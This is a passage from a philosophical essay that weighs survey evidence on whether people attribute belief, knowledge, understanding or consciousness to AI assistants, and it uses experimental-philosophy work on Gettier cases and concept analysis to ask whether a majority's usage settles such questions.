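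A second study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), used the same scale and published more detail. The researchers questioned 410 US adults, recruited to match the census by age and gender, in July and August 2024. On the scale, 1 meant "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant "clearly has conscious experiences". Of the participants, 43 per cent chose 1 and 57 per cent chose a higher number. The median rating for ChatGPT was 6. It would be very odd to report a person who answers 6 as saying that ChatGPT is conscious. Colombatto and colleagues say only that most participants allowed "some possibility" of consciousness, which is accurate.

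The same difficulty arises with shorter scales. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) describes an online survey in which 123 people, nearly all under 50, rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose 1, "completely unlikely", and the study concludes that over 90 per cent thought AI could be conscious in some way. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people answered the question "How likely is it that a computer could ever become conscious?", also on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.28, below the midpoint, and this study concludes that people thought it relatively unlikely.

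A single set of answers could support both conclusions, even though they sound opposed. Suppose that of a hundred people, 20 choose 1, 50 choose 2, 20 choose 3 and 10 choose 4. Then 80 per cent have chosen a number above the minimum, and the average is 2.2. Neither summary shows how many people would say yes if they had to choose between yes, no and unsure, which is what anyone applying the majority rule would need to know.

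*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a large survey that did offer those three answers, using nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023. Asked whether any AI system is currently sentient, 18.8 per cent said yes, 42.2 per cent said no and 39.0 per cent weren't sure. "Sentient" usually means capable of feeling, so this question still isn't about belief. But the survey is the best evidence that the American public was divided about AI minds, since no answer reached half and nearly as many people were unsure as said no.

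In the 2021 wave of the same survey, about 35 per cent of respondents said that sentient AI is possible, 24 per cent said that it isn't, and 42 per cent didn't know. The share who denied that robots could ever have thoughts and intentions was twice as large in the Swedish pilot. This is surprising, since many philosophers think that having thoughts demands less of a machine than having feelings does. The comparison doesn't show that ordinary speakers disagree with those philosophers, because the two samples differed in country, age and recruitment method, and "robot" may suggest something simpler than "AI". But it does suggest that one survey's figures can't be used to answer the other's question.

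There is no clear trend over time either. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that Americans attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021. But in the studies that used the hundred-point scale, the share of participants who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2024. The later study also included a task in which participants took advice from ChatGPT, but this doesn't obviously explain the change, because people who did that task first gave slightly higher ratings for consciousness.

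People also seem to disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* reports an earlier survey in which the same feature of an LLM's replies made some respondents more inclined to think it conscious and others less so. For example, one reader could take "I might be wrong" as a sign of self-awareness, while another could take it as a company's standard disclaimer. If people respond in opposite ways to the same evidence, showing them more of an assistant's conversation may not bring them closer to agreement.

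### Knowing things without holding beliefs

In another group of studies, people rate an AI system on a long list of mental capacities. These studies come closer to the brother's claims, because the lists include knowing, reasoning and, in one case, holding beliefs.

In the 2025 study of ChatGPT, participants rated it on 20 capacities, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The ratings fell into two groups. Capacities connected with intelligence, including knowing, reasoning, memory and planning, averaged 59, while those connected with experience, such as fear, hope and pleasure, averaged 12. The list did not include "believing" or "understanding".

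Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used a longer list. In November 2024 they had 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI rate LLMs on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. They then looked for capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together and found three groups:

- The "cognitive" group, which includes knowing things, reasoning about things and remembering things, averaged 4.60.
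- The "emotional" group averaged 1.75. Despite its name, it includes holding beliefs, having thoughts and having intentions, along with free will and self-awareness.
- The "physiological" group, which includes feeling tired, averaged 1.12.

A second study, of 604 people in August 2025, covered ten of the same capacities (five cognitive and five emotional) and found much the same pattern.

People's ratings of LLMs for holding beliefs were similar to their ratings for free will, not to their ratings for knowing things. Most philosophers think that a person who knows something also believes it, and Cappelen and Dever relied on this view to argue that LLMs have beliefs because they know things. These participants seem to have attributed knowledge but not belief to LLMs.

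They may not have been contradicting the philosophers, because both phrases have other readings. "Knowing things" can mean no more than containing a lot of information, as when someone says an encyclopaedia knows everything about frogs. "Holding beliefs" suggests religious or political convictions, which people may deny to an assistant while still saying that it believes the deposit is due on 1 March. The brother was making only this smaller kind of claim. *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* describes a way to check how people read such phrases. It asked participants whether a robot held opinions on various things, then asked the same questions with "you" in place of "the robot". If many people said that they held no beliefs about when their own rent was due, a survey about AI would need a different phrase.

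The wording may matter just as much for "think". In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, LLMs scored 57.7 out of 100 for thinking analytically, although "having thoughts" is in the low-rated emotional group and most of the Swedish participants denied that robots have thoughts. Perhaps people more readily apply a verb for something a machine does than a noun for something it has. But "having intelligence" is in the cognitive group, so that can't be the whole explanation. Anthis and colleagues also report a score of 41.7 for understanding human values. This is the closest any of these surveys of the public comes to the brother's second claim, though values are harder to understand than a lease.

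Averages also don't show how many people are on each side. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale could mean that everybody chose 4, or that half the sample chose 1 and the other half chose 7. Under the majority rule, the speakers would be undecided in the first case and evenly split in the second. An average for a group of capacities is even less informative, because holding beliefs may have scored higher or lower than the rest of its group.

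Chen and colleagues also tested how easily these opinions change. Most participants first watched a video of less than five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions, and the rest watched nothing. Those who saw the companion video gave ratings about half a point higher than the others for both cognitive and emotional capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. If such a short video can change how much people attribute to LLMs, their opinions aren't very settled. Even with the increase, the ratings for emotional capacities stayed well below the middle of the scale.

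The machine video explained how an LLM generates text, so it serves as an informal test of how deep these concepts are. It changed how positively people felt about LLMs and how confident they were in using them, but the study found no sign that it changed which capacities they thought LLMs had. This is some evidence that "knowing" and "reasoning" are fairly shallow as people apply them to LLMs, but it is weak because some participants may already have known roughly how LLMs work, and nothing in the video would count decisively against knowing or reasoning.

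### What people say when nobody asks

A questionnaire supplies the words, so it can't show which ones people would have chosen for themselves. Collections of ordinary writing are better evidence of that. In the study that News From The States reported, news writers used fewer mental verbs for AI than commentators had supposed. But journalists write with more care than most people talk, and an editor may change "thinks" to "calculates" before publication, so news articles are weak evidence of how people talk about AI in conversation.

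People's own accounts of their dealings with machines fall somewhere between questionnaire answers and ordinary conversation. Shank and Gott (2019) collected such accounts for *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, several years before ChatGPT. In one of their two surveys, they asked people to describe an encounter with an AI that had, among other possibilities, expressed desires or beliefs. Several readers then discarded the stories that didn't fit the request. The remaining stories show that some people could already think of a suitable case. They don't show that these people would have used the word "belief" unprompted, or that they thought the machine had the beliefs it expressed.

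Some spontaneous remarks are certainly literal. In 2022 an engineer at Google said publicly that LaMDA, one of the company's conversational systems, was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he based this on its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and itself. Google and most scientists who commented rejected the claim. The engineer clearly meant it literally, since he argued for it and stood by it when others denied it. Most remarks about what an assistant thinks go unchallenged, so the speaker never has to show whether she would defend them.

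### Saying "it thinks" and believing it

A person may say that an AI assistant "thinks the deposit is due on 1 March" and later say that today's machines have no thoughts. This seems to be common. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of many studies which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit don't have them.

The philosopher Edoardo Datteri, who worked on the Swedish pilot, explains this kind of inconsistency by distinguishing between uttering a sentence that ascribes a mental state and believing what the sentence says. He reserves the word "attribution" for the belief. On his definition, John attributes to a robot the desire to hurt him if and only if John believes that the robot wants to hurt him, whether or not he says so. The tenant who says "it thinks" in the morning has uttered an ascription, but if she doesn't believe that the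 assistant thinks, she hasn't attributed a thought to it. In that case, her denial in the afternoon contradicts her earlier statement but is consistent with what she believed when she made it.

People can attribute mental states to something without believing that it has a mind. In a well-known experiment from the 1940s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle. Many described the shapes as chasing, hiding and wanting to escape, though presumably none of them thought that a triangle could be afraid. Thellman and colleagues give the similar example of someone who says that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes.

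They also separate belief from acceptance. Belief is involuntary, but we can choose to accept a claim for some purpose, treating it as true without being convinced. A user who wants to guess an assistant's next answer may accept that it thinks the deposit is due on 1 March, then drop the idea when the conversation ends. Thellman and colleagues reasoned that people revise what they merely accept more readily than what they believe. Since most participants kept the same answer after reflecting, they suggest that the answers expressed beliefs. They treat this conclusion as provisional, and the reflection was too brief to support a firmer one.

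Datteri's distinction shows how the two remarks can coexist, but not that they always coexist in this way. Some speakers may sincerely mean both. In earlier work on how people understand systems such as ChatGPT, Datteri (2023) described two styles of explanation. One relies on the common-sense idea of a mental representation, and the other is closer to how classical cognitive science describes the structure of the mind. A speaker who switches between the two could mean in the morning that the assistant has processed the date in a certain way, and in the afternoon that it has no thoughts like her own. Both remarks might then be true.

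A researcher would have to question the speaker further to find out which explanation is right. Even ticking "Today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions" on a questionnaire isn't strictly enough, because ticking a sentence is another way of uttering it. But a questionnaire at least gives people a reason to say what they believe, whereas in conversation they may only want to be brief.

People's behaviour is also evidence of what they believe. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing what they took to be ChatGPT's. When the two answers differed, they switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT higher for intelligence, which included knowing and reasoning, switched considerably more often, while those who rated it higher for experience switched slightly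 less often. But people also rely on maps and thermometers, and taking an assistant's advice doesn't require believing that it has beliefs.

This weakens Cappelen and Dever's appeal to the judgement of users all over the world that LLMs understand them. The public surveys suggest that many people think LLMs know things and can reason, but none measured whether users think an LLM understands what they say to it. Many users may well think so, but the way people talk to their assistants isn't enough to establish it.

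### Researchers and philosophers

In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, 480 researchers who work on language processing responded to the claim that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of these, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed, even though the claim was about a possible model rather than an existing one and the phrase "in some non-trivial sense" made it easier to accept. They responded a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so the result may not describe researchers' opinions now.

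Philosophers were less evenly divided about Searle's Chinese room. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which covered academic philosophers mostly in English-speaking countries, 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, and 18 per cent towards the view that it does. Some of the rest rejected the choice or were undecided. The question could be read as being about the man or the whole system, so philosophers who agreed about both could have given different answers.

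Neither group is a sample of ordinary speakers, and both groups' answers probably reflect theories of understanding as well as a feel for the word. The researchers also had a professional interest in the matter. More recent evidence of expert opinion is indirect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, still presents a sceptical case about whether LLMs understand language, followed by replies. This suggests that some people still take the sceptics seriously, though a textbook may go on covering a dispute after most experts have made up their minds.

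### Majorities and splits

How clear a majority is can depend on whether one counts people who say they don't know. In the Swedish pilot, 71 per cent of all participants denied that today's robots have thoughts, but among those who took a side the figure was 94 per cent. A pollster who thinks the undecided only lack information could reasonably leave them out. But if they know the facts and still can't say whether the word applies, they belong in the count, because their indecision is part of the evidence about what the word covers.

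The clearest results are about whole classes of machines or groups of capacities, and only specialists answered direct questions about understanding. No participant in these studies read a conversation like the tenant's, learned how the assistant produced its replies, and then judged whether the assistant believed that the deposit was due on 1 March or understood the lease. In the table, "leans" marks results that are averages or positions on a scale, which don't show whether a majority held the view.

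| Respondents | What they judged | Result | Majority or split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 Swedish readers (Thellman and colleagues) | Thoughts and intentions in today's robots | 71% deny, 24% don't know, 5% affirm | Majority for denial, and a clear one without the don't-knows |
| The same 66 | Thoughts and intentions in robots in principle | 52% deny, 30% don't know, 18% affirm | Split |
| US adults (Anthis and colleagues) | Whether any current AI is sentient | 42% no, 39% not sure, 19% yes | Split |
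| 410 US adults (Colombatto and colleagues) | Consciousness in ChatGPT | 43% at the bottom of the scale, median 6 out of 100 | Leans towards no |
| The same 410 | Knowing, reasoning and similar capacities in ChatGPT | Average 59 out of 100 | Leans slightly towards yes |
| 470 US adults (Chen and colleagues) | Knowing, reasoning and similar capacities in LLMs | Average 4.60 out of 7 | Leans slightly towards yes |
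| The same 470 | Holding beliefs, having thoughts and similar capacities in LLMs | Average 1.75 out of 7 | Leans strongly towards no |
| 480 language-processing researchers | Whether a text-only model could understand language | 51% agree, 49% disagree | Split |
| Academic philosophers | Whether the Chinese room understands | 67% no, 18% yes | Majority for no, but not an overwhelming one |

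## Whether most speakers can misapply their own concept

Even if 90 out of 100 people said that the assistant believed the deposit was due on 1 March, the flatmate could reply that they were wrong. That reply is justified only if something besides what most people say makes a verdict right or wrong, or if their answers are poor evidence of what their concept covers.

### Whales, elms and arthritis

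For a long time most people called whales fish. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, holds that they said something false. This is more natural than the view that a majority fixes what a word covers, on which they seem to have been right and whales stopped being fish when people changed their minds. Weatherson thinks the mistake was partly about the concept of fish. Someone could have corrected it without learning anything new about whales, by learning enough about cod and herring to see that living in water wasn't the most important thing fish had in common. But on Carnap's account, people who called whales fish made no mistake, so the example is less decisive than it looks.

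Externalists hold that what a word applies to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Putnam argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. If a traveller had brought home a jug of XYZ, everyone would have called it water, and on Putnam's view everyone would have been wrong. He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms because he relied on people who could. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge concluded that the patient had the ordinary concept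 all along and had misapplied it.

Jackson replies that people's willingness to defer is part of how they use a word. Speakers in 1750 used "water" for whatever was the same stuff as the liquid in their rivers, so they would have taken back their verdict on the jug if a chemist had shown them the difference, just as the patient takes back his verdict on his thigh. On this view, most people can misapply a word now, but not after hearing the facts and the experts they trust. A pollster in 1750 would only have needed to tell people that the jug held a different compound.

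The reply works only for words on which people defer to experts. When the question is whether the assistant believes something, the tenant may well trust an engineer about what happens inside it, as the Swedish participants who said they knew too little about AI presumably would. She is much less likely to trust a psychologist who tells her that, because of how her memory works, she has never believed anything about her deposit. She would more likely conclude that the psychologist was using "believe" in some special sense.

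People might also be wrong about belief if it is a natural kind, a group whose members are alike because they share a nature, as samples of water do. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that every human belief examined so far depends on one type of memory trace. If "belief" worked like "water", anything without such traces would have no beliefs, including a neighbour who stored information in some other way but had paid her rent on time for twenty years and could explain why. Few people would accept this about the neighbour, so the absence of the trace can't be enough to show that the assistant has no beliefs.

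The shared nature might be more abstract, such as a particular way of storing information and using it to act. The neighbour would then qualify, and 90 people could be wrong about the assistant much as people were wrong about whales. But somebody would first have to discover such a nature, and speakers would have to care about it more than about the features they had relied on. Research on LLMs has not yet produced such a discovery.

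### When a simpler theory disagrees with nearly everyone

Weatherson thinks a majority can be wrong even about a word like "know", for which nobody has found a hidden substance. He assumes for the sake of argument that everyone denies that the people in Gettier cases, such as the one with the stopped station clock, have knowledge. But he argues that knowledge may still be justified true belief.

Weatherson's argument depends on a theory of meaning taken from David Lewis. A word means the property that best balances fitting the verdicts speakers give with being natural, or grouping things that really belong together. Weatherson turns this into four tests for an analysis. It should have few counterexamples, and especially few that people feel strongly about. It should have no unacceptable general consequences, use theoretically important terms, and be simple. The justified-true-belief theory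 does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the other three.

Weatherson argues that two people can disagree about quite a few cases and still mean the same property by "know", because natural properties are scarce and there is no other one nearby. So someone who started to say "he knows" about the man with the stopped clock would not necessarily be giving the word a new meaning. Weatherson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins. If a child says that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect his politics, but if he said that it is fair that dreams are purple, we would suspect that he didn't know what "fair" means. On this theory, a majority can be wrong about some cases but not about nearly all of them.

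Weatherson also points out that many people find each of the following claims true:

1. Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
2. We know many things about the world around us.
3. Some victims of massive deception, whose beliefs about the world are mostly false, have the same evidence as we do.
4. Whatever anyone knows is true.

The four claims can't all be true. The first three imply that the victims know everything we know about the world around us. Together with the fourth, this implies that their beliefs about it are true, but most of them are false. This is awkward for anyone who lets majorities decide. If everyone were consistent, each person would reject at least one of the four claims, so the claims couldn't all have more than 75 per cent support. If all four had 90 per cent support, many people would be contradicting themselves, and at least one of the majorities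 would be wrong. The majority rule counts verdicts about cases rather than general claims, but these verdicts can conflict in the same way, and the rule provides no way to decide which to reject.

Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, later asked whether there is a methodological argument for the justified-true-belief theory. His title compares analyzing a concept to fitting a curve. A scientist who draws a curve through scattered measurements doesn't make it pass through every point, because some of the scatter is error, and perhaps an analysis shouldn't fit every verdict either. But a verdict that nearly everyone gives about every case of a certain type differs from random error. If all the measurements at one end of a graph were above the curve, the scientist would suspect that the curve was wrong.

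Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson that Gettier cases also count against the theory's claim to naturalness. A belief can be justified and true because its justification is connected to its truth, as when you read a working clock, or by coincidence, as when you read the stopped one. If these cases have little in common, "justified true belief" groups two different things. Weatherson finds the argument compelling at first sight. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines his defence of the theory and adds a new one, but still concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

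It is also unclear why naturalness should matter to people who don't think it does. Balaguer thought appealing to it was cheating. Weatherson's best evidence is that people change how they use words to fit better theories, as they did with "fish", which he takes to show that they are committed to natural categories. If so, naturalness matters because speakers are committed to it, and we can test for that commitment by showing them the simpler theory and asking whether they withdraw their verdicts. Most people withdrew the verdict that whales are fish. But most philosophers still deny that you know the time when a stopped clock happens to show it, though they have known for sixty years how simple the justified-true-belief theory is.

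A theorist could put the same test to the 90 people who think the assistant believes something, by showing them an account of belief that is simpler than their own usage and excludes the assistant. Weatherson thinks there is only one reasonably natural property near our use of "know". But there seem to be at least two near our use of "believe": a state that guides what a system says and does, and a state that does this and also involves experience. Neither is obviously more natural than the other, so simplicity alone is unlikely to show that 90 people out of 100 have chosen the wrong one.

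### Verdicts without a theory behind them

Jackson assumes that a folk theory guides people's verdicts, but Stich and Weinberg point out that many psychologists would explain at least some verdicts differently. On one model, a person stores exemplars, which are detailed descriptions of particular members of a category. She unconsciously compares a new item with them and applies the word if the item is similar enough to any one. In a more complicated version, which Stich and Weinberg find more plausible, her recent experience activates only some of the exemplars and affects how similar the new item has to be.

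Suppose a woman's exemplars for "believes" include her dog and a colleague who reads contracts for a living. She applies the word to anything that scores at least 0.6 for similarity to the exemplar she has in mind, and the assistant scores 0.7 against the colleague and 0.3 against the dog. If she hears about the lease at work, where the colleague is fresh in her mind, she says that the assistant believes the deposit is due on 1 March. If she hears about it while walking the dog, she says that it doesn't. She makes no mistake of fact or logic either time. She has no underlying theory for her verdicts to reveal, because a set of exemplars isn't true or false and nothing follows from it.

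Jackson has an answer to the simple version. Being similar enough to a stored example is a condition that things either meet or don't, so the speaker's verdicts would still follow a pattern that an analyst could describe. The answer doesn't work for the more complicated version, in which the condition differs between the office and the park. The majority rule has the same difficulty. A poll could find 80 per cent in favour after a week of news stories about AI colleagues and 40 per cent after a week of stories about talking parrots. Unless the pollster had a reason to trust one week's answers over the other's, she should conclude that the speakers have no settled verdict.

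Stich and Weinberg said only that it was worth investigating how far the exemplar model applies to the words philosophers care about, and the question is still open. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as fruit, weapons and vehicles. Four categories had only one listed attribute that was true of all twenty members, and the other two had none. Weatherson replies that participants had only ninety seconds for each thing. If someone doubts that a tomato is a fruit, other speakers can explain that it contains the plant's seeds, so they know of a common feature even if they don't think of it at once. It is much harder to think of a similar explanation that would satisfy someone who doubted that the assistant believes anything, so "believe" may fit the exemplar model better than "fruit" does.

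Mark Johnston and Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Concepts, Analysis, Generics and the Canberra Plan* (2012), give a different reason for doubting that a folk theory determines what our words cover. They argue that the beliefs that guide our use of a word are mostly generic, like the belief that tigers are striped. Generic beliefs allow for exceptions, and no simple rule fixes how many. Leslie gives examples in *Generics Oversimplified* (2015). "Ducks lay eggs" seems true and "ducks are female" doesn't, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" seems true, although only about one per cent of them do, while "books are paperbacks" seems false, although more than 80 per cent are.

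If what people know about belief is generic in this way, they can't use it to work out which things have beliefs. "People act on what they believe" is plausible as a generic claim, but it doesn't imply that something which never acts has no beliefs, just as "tigers are striped" doesn't imply that an animal without stripes isn't a tiger. A list of the platitudes used earlier to illustrate Lewis's method has the same limitation, because each is only a claim that one thing tends to cause another.

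A defender of case verdicts can reply that people recognise a stripeless tiger as a tiger, so they must be going by more than their generic beliefs. This is a good reply about tigers, because people probably assume that tigers have a common ancestry or inner nature and can apply the word to odd specimens on that basis. But it is doubtful that they assume anything similar about believers. If they have only generic beliefs about people to go on, 90 of them might agree about the assistant because they noticed the same feature, perhaps its fluent English. They would be extending the word in the same way, and their agreement wouldn't show that the concept had covered the assistant before the pollster asked.

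### What most people say about knowledge

Stich and Weinberg deny that a teacher who asks a class about a Gettier case is running a serious poll. The students are at elite universities and have chosen to study philosophy. The teacher is in charge of the class and has a strong view about the answer, and students who disagree tend to keep quiet during a public show of hands.

With Shaun Nichols, they gave questionnaires to people from different backgrounds. In one case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that somebody has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Of those with a European background, 74 per cent answered "only believes", as most philosophers would. But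 57 per cent of those with an East Asian background and 61 per cent of those with an Indian or Pakistani background answered "really knows".

Many philosophers found this alarming, but the two Asian groups had only 23 members each. The majorities were 13 and 14 people, and the margin of error for a group that size is about twenty percentage points. According to *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution*, three independent teams later repeated the study and didn't find the differences. When the philosopher John Turri presented one of the original Gettier cases in stages to 27 people in India, 85 per cent denied that the person in the case had knowledge.

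Stich himself then took part in a larger study, *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues 2015), which questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one story, Paul's wife Mary Jones is late home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack, so Paul is right that she is in hospital, but only by luck. In the other story, a man has good but faked evidence that one colleague has been to Las Vegas, when a different colleague has secretly been there. After each story, participants first chose between "knows" and "doesn't know", and later between saying that the person knows and saying that he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know.

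| Survey | Participants | Question | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stich and Weinberg | European background | "Really knows" or "only believes" | 74% |
| The same | 23 with East Asian background | The same | 43% |
| The same | 23 with South Asian background | The same | 39% |
| Turri | 27 in India | A Gettier case in stages | 85% |
| Machery and colleagues | 245 in four countries | "Knows" or "feels like he knows" but doesn't | 65% to 95%, depending on country and story |
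| The same | The Bengali speakers among them | "Knows" or "doesn't know" | 32.5% to 37.5% |

Most Bengali speakers said that the person knew when they chose simply between "knows" and "doesn't know", but most said that he didn't when the alternative was that he "feels like he knows" but "doesn't actually know". Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", doesn't always separate knowing from believing. If so, the two majority answers were about different concepts. The phrase "doesn't actually know" may also have pushed people towards denial. Either way, a pollster who had asked only one of the questions would have reported a clear majority without knowing that it depended on the wording.

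Later studies covered many more people. Machery et al. (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition*, surveyed 24 sites in 17 languages, and *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* reports that participants in these studies shared the philosophers' verdict. Turri and other researchers had found no sign that people treated Gettier cases involving counterfeit objects differently from ordinary knowledge. *Registered Replication Report* describes a larger test, with three stories and 4,724 participants in 19 regions, that did find a difference. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared cases in which a person's evidence is genuine with cases in which it only appears to be. Not all of their results fit the idea that this difference matters equally in the United States and India.

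Philosophers seem to have been largely right about what most people say in Gettier cases, though a show of hands was poor evidence for it. They had also discussed knowledge with students for decades before anyone ran a careful survey. Nobody has had that much practice at predicting what people will say about AI systems, and the surveys on AI contain some surprises, such as much lower ratings for "holding beliefs" than for "knowing things". Earlier research had found that English speakers sometimes say that a person knows something but deny that she believes it, and *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* reports the same pattern among Korean and Chinese speakers. So people who grant an LLM knowledge but not belief may not be treating it as a special case.

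### Competence and the questionnaire

All these surveys assume that people's answers show what their concepts cover. Kauppinen (2007) denies this in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*. He thinks that when philosophers claim "we would say" something about a case, they mean that competent speakers would say it if they considered the case under good conditions and were influenced only by the meaning of the words. He calls such verdicts robust intuitions. He calls the answers people tick on a questionnaire surface intuitions, which may come from haste, a poor grasp of the word, or a wish to avoid giving the wrong impression.

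A majority can be wrong by its own standards, as Kauppinen shows with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Some people forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean the usual thing by "plus", because they agree that they got the sum wrong when someone points out the slip. If most people made the same slip, most answers to some sums in a poll would be wrong.

Everyday speech also supports Kauppinen's worry about false impressions. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle claimed that we call actions voluntary or involuntary only when someone seems to be at fault. But "I had lunch voluntarily" sounds odd because it suggests that there was some doubt about it, not because it is false. People might similarly refuse to say that the assistant believes something because they would sound as if they took it for a person.

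Blame can influence answers too. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company starts a programme for profit and says he doesn't care how it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77 per cent said he did not help it intentionally. Perhaps intention depends on whether the outcome is bad, as Knobe concluded, but people may also have said "intentionally" because they wanted to blame the chairman. Kauppinen doubts that a questionnaire can distinguish these explanations.

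A survey can separate blame from knowledge, at least roughly, and the answer may differ from one group to another. *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to say that someone knew what would happen when the outcome was bad, even if he was right only by luck. To test whether blame explained this, the philosopher Wesley Buckwalter wrote a version in which the person who might know wasn't the person who did wrong. The effect remained, and Korean participants showed it as well, but Chinese participants did not. On a scale from −7 to 7 that combined their answers with their confidence, the Chinese participants scored 0.64 when the outcome was bad and 0.62 when it was good. In an earlier version, where one person filled both roles, they had scored 2.67 and −0.19.

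Kauppinen's second argument is about the people who disagree with the majority. In a survey by Nichols, nearly 85 per cent said that a psychopath who feels no reluctance to hurt people can really understand that hurting them is wrong. If each answer revealed the speaker's own concept, the other 15 per cent would have a different concept, and the two groups would be talking about different things. Kauppinen thinks that is absurd, since they plainly disagree. But if the answers don't reveal people's concepts, he sees no point in collecting them. Nor can we assume that the minority made the mistake, because they may have been more careful.

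This leaves out the possibility that answers are fallible evidence of a shared concept, as thermometer readings are fallible evidence of the temperature. Suppose 101 people answer independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of giving the verdict they would give after careful thought. If that verdict is the same for all of them, the majority will match it in more than 9,999 surveys out of 10,000. But if something misleads them all, such as a fluent style, and lowers the chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong in about 98 surveys out of 100. Asking more people would make a wrong majority even more likely. So researchers need to rule out shared sources of error by some means other than the size of the majority.

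Kauppinen would replace surveys with dialogue, in which the philosopher asks people for their reasons, offers similar cases and checks whether they still want to say the same thing. Kauppinen admits that the philosopher's questions may lead people to particular answers. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, quotes a scene from a British television comedy that illustrates this danger. A civil servant asks his colleague about teenage crime and discipline, and gets him to support compulsory military service. He then asks about war and guns, and gets him to oppose it. Lenman says that the colleague has had "quite a good philosophy tutorial" and has found out that his opinion wasn't stable. But the colleague found this out only because he heard both sets of questions. After the first set alone, he would have seemed to have a considered opinion.

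Kauppinen accepts that a philosopher would have to withdraw a claim about an ordinary concept if a clear majority of robust intuitions went against it. The majority rule also counts considered verdicts, so the two views differ mainly about which answers to leave out. Kauppinen would exclude incompetent speakers, but identifying them requires already knowing how the word should apply. Surveys have this problem too. Machery and colleagues were studying justified beliefs, so they had good reason to leave out participants who didn't think the beliefs in the stories were justified, which reduced their sample from 521 to 245. But a pollster who left out everyone with an unusual view of what belief requires would be deciding the result in advance.

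### A majority that would carry weight

Researchers could deal with most of these difficulties by surveying people about the assistant and, after they give their verdicts, asking what would change their minds. If most of them would take back "it believes" on learning that the assistant had no single record of the date, then what counts is whether it has one, and an engineer may be able to find out. If nothing an engineer or psychologist might discover would make them take it back, the flatmate can't use hidden facts to argue that they are wrong.

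The pollster should also ask on different days and in different words, with some people reading about human experts first and others about parrots. She should vary the outcome, so that the tenant loses money in one version but not in another. If more people say the assistant "believed" the deposit was due on 1 March in the version where its later mistake costs the tenant a late fee, some of them are probably looking for something to blame. She should let participants answer that a statement is true but odd. If she runs the poll in other languages, she would need to check that the verb doesn't cover two concepts, as *jáná* may.

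Finally, the brother could ask every participant why a person who made the same slip would still count as believing something, and the flatmate could ask whether a parrot that had learned the same answers would also count. Verdicts that participants still held after both interviews would be close to what Kauppinen means by robust intuitions, and the pollster would not have to decide in advance who was competent.

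If 90 out of 100 people still said that the assistant believed the deposit was due on 1 March, the flatmate would need to do more than point out that majorities have been wrong before. People were wrong to call whales fish because fish share something that whales lack, and people came to care about it more than living in water. The flatmate would have to identify something that believers share and the assistant lacks, and explain why it should matter to people who kept their verdict after hearing about it.

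## What a split in usage shows

Suppose the pollster takes all these precautions and the result is 52 to 48. Suppose also that her hundred people represent speakers in general exactly, so that chance has nothing to do with it. Under the majority rule, it is then an open question whether the assistant believed that the deposit was due on 1 March. But at least four different explanations would fit the count:

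1. Everyone has the same concept of belief, and it is indeterminate whether it applies to the assistant.
2. The word "believe" expresses two concepts, or has two senses, and the assistant falls under only one of them.
3. Everyone has the same concept, and it does give an answer, but people have different information about the assistant.
4. The way people use the word fixes an answer, but nobody can work out from usage what the answer is.

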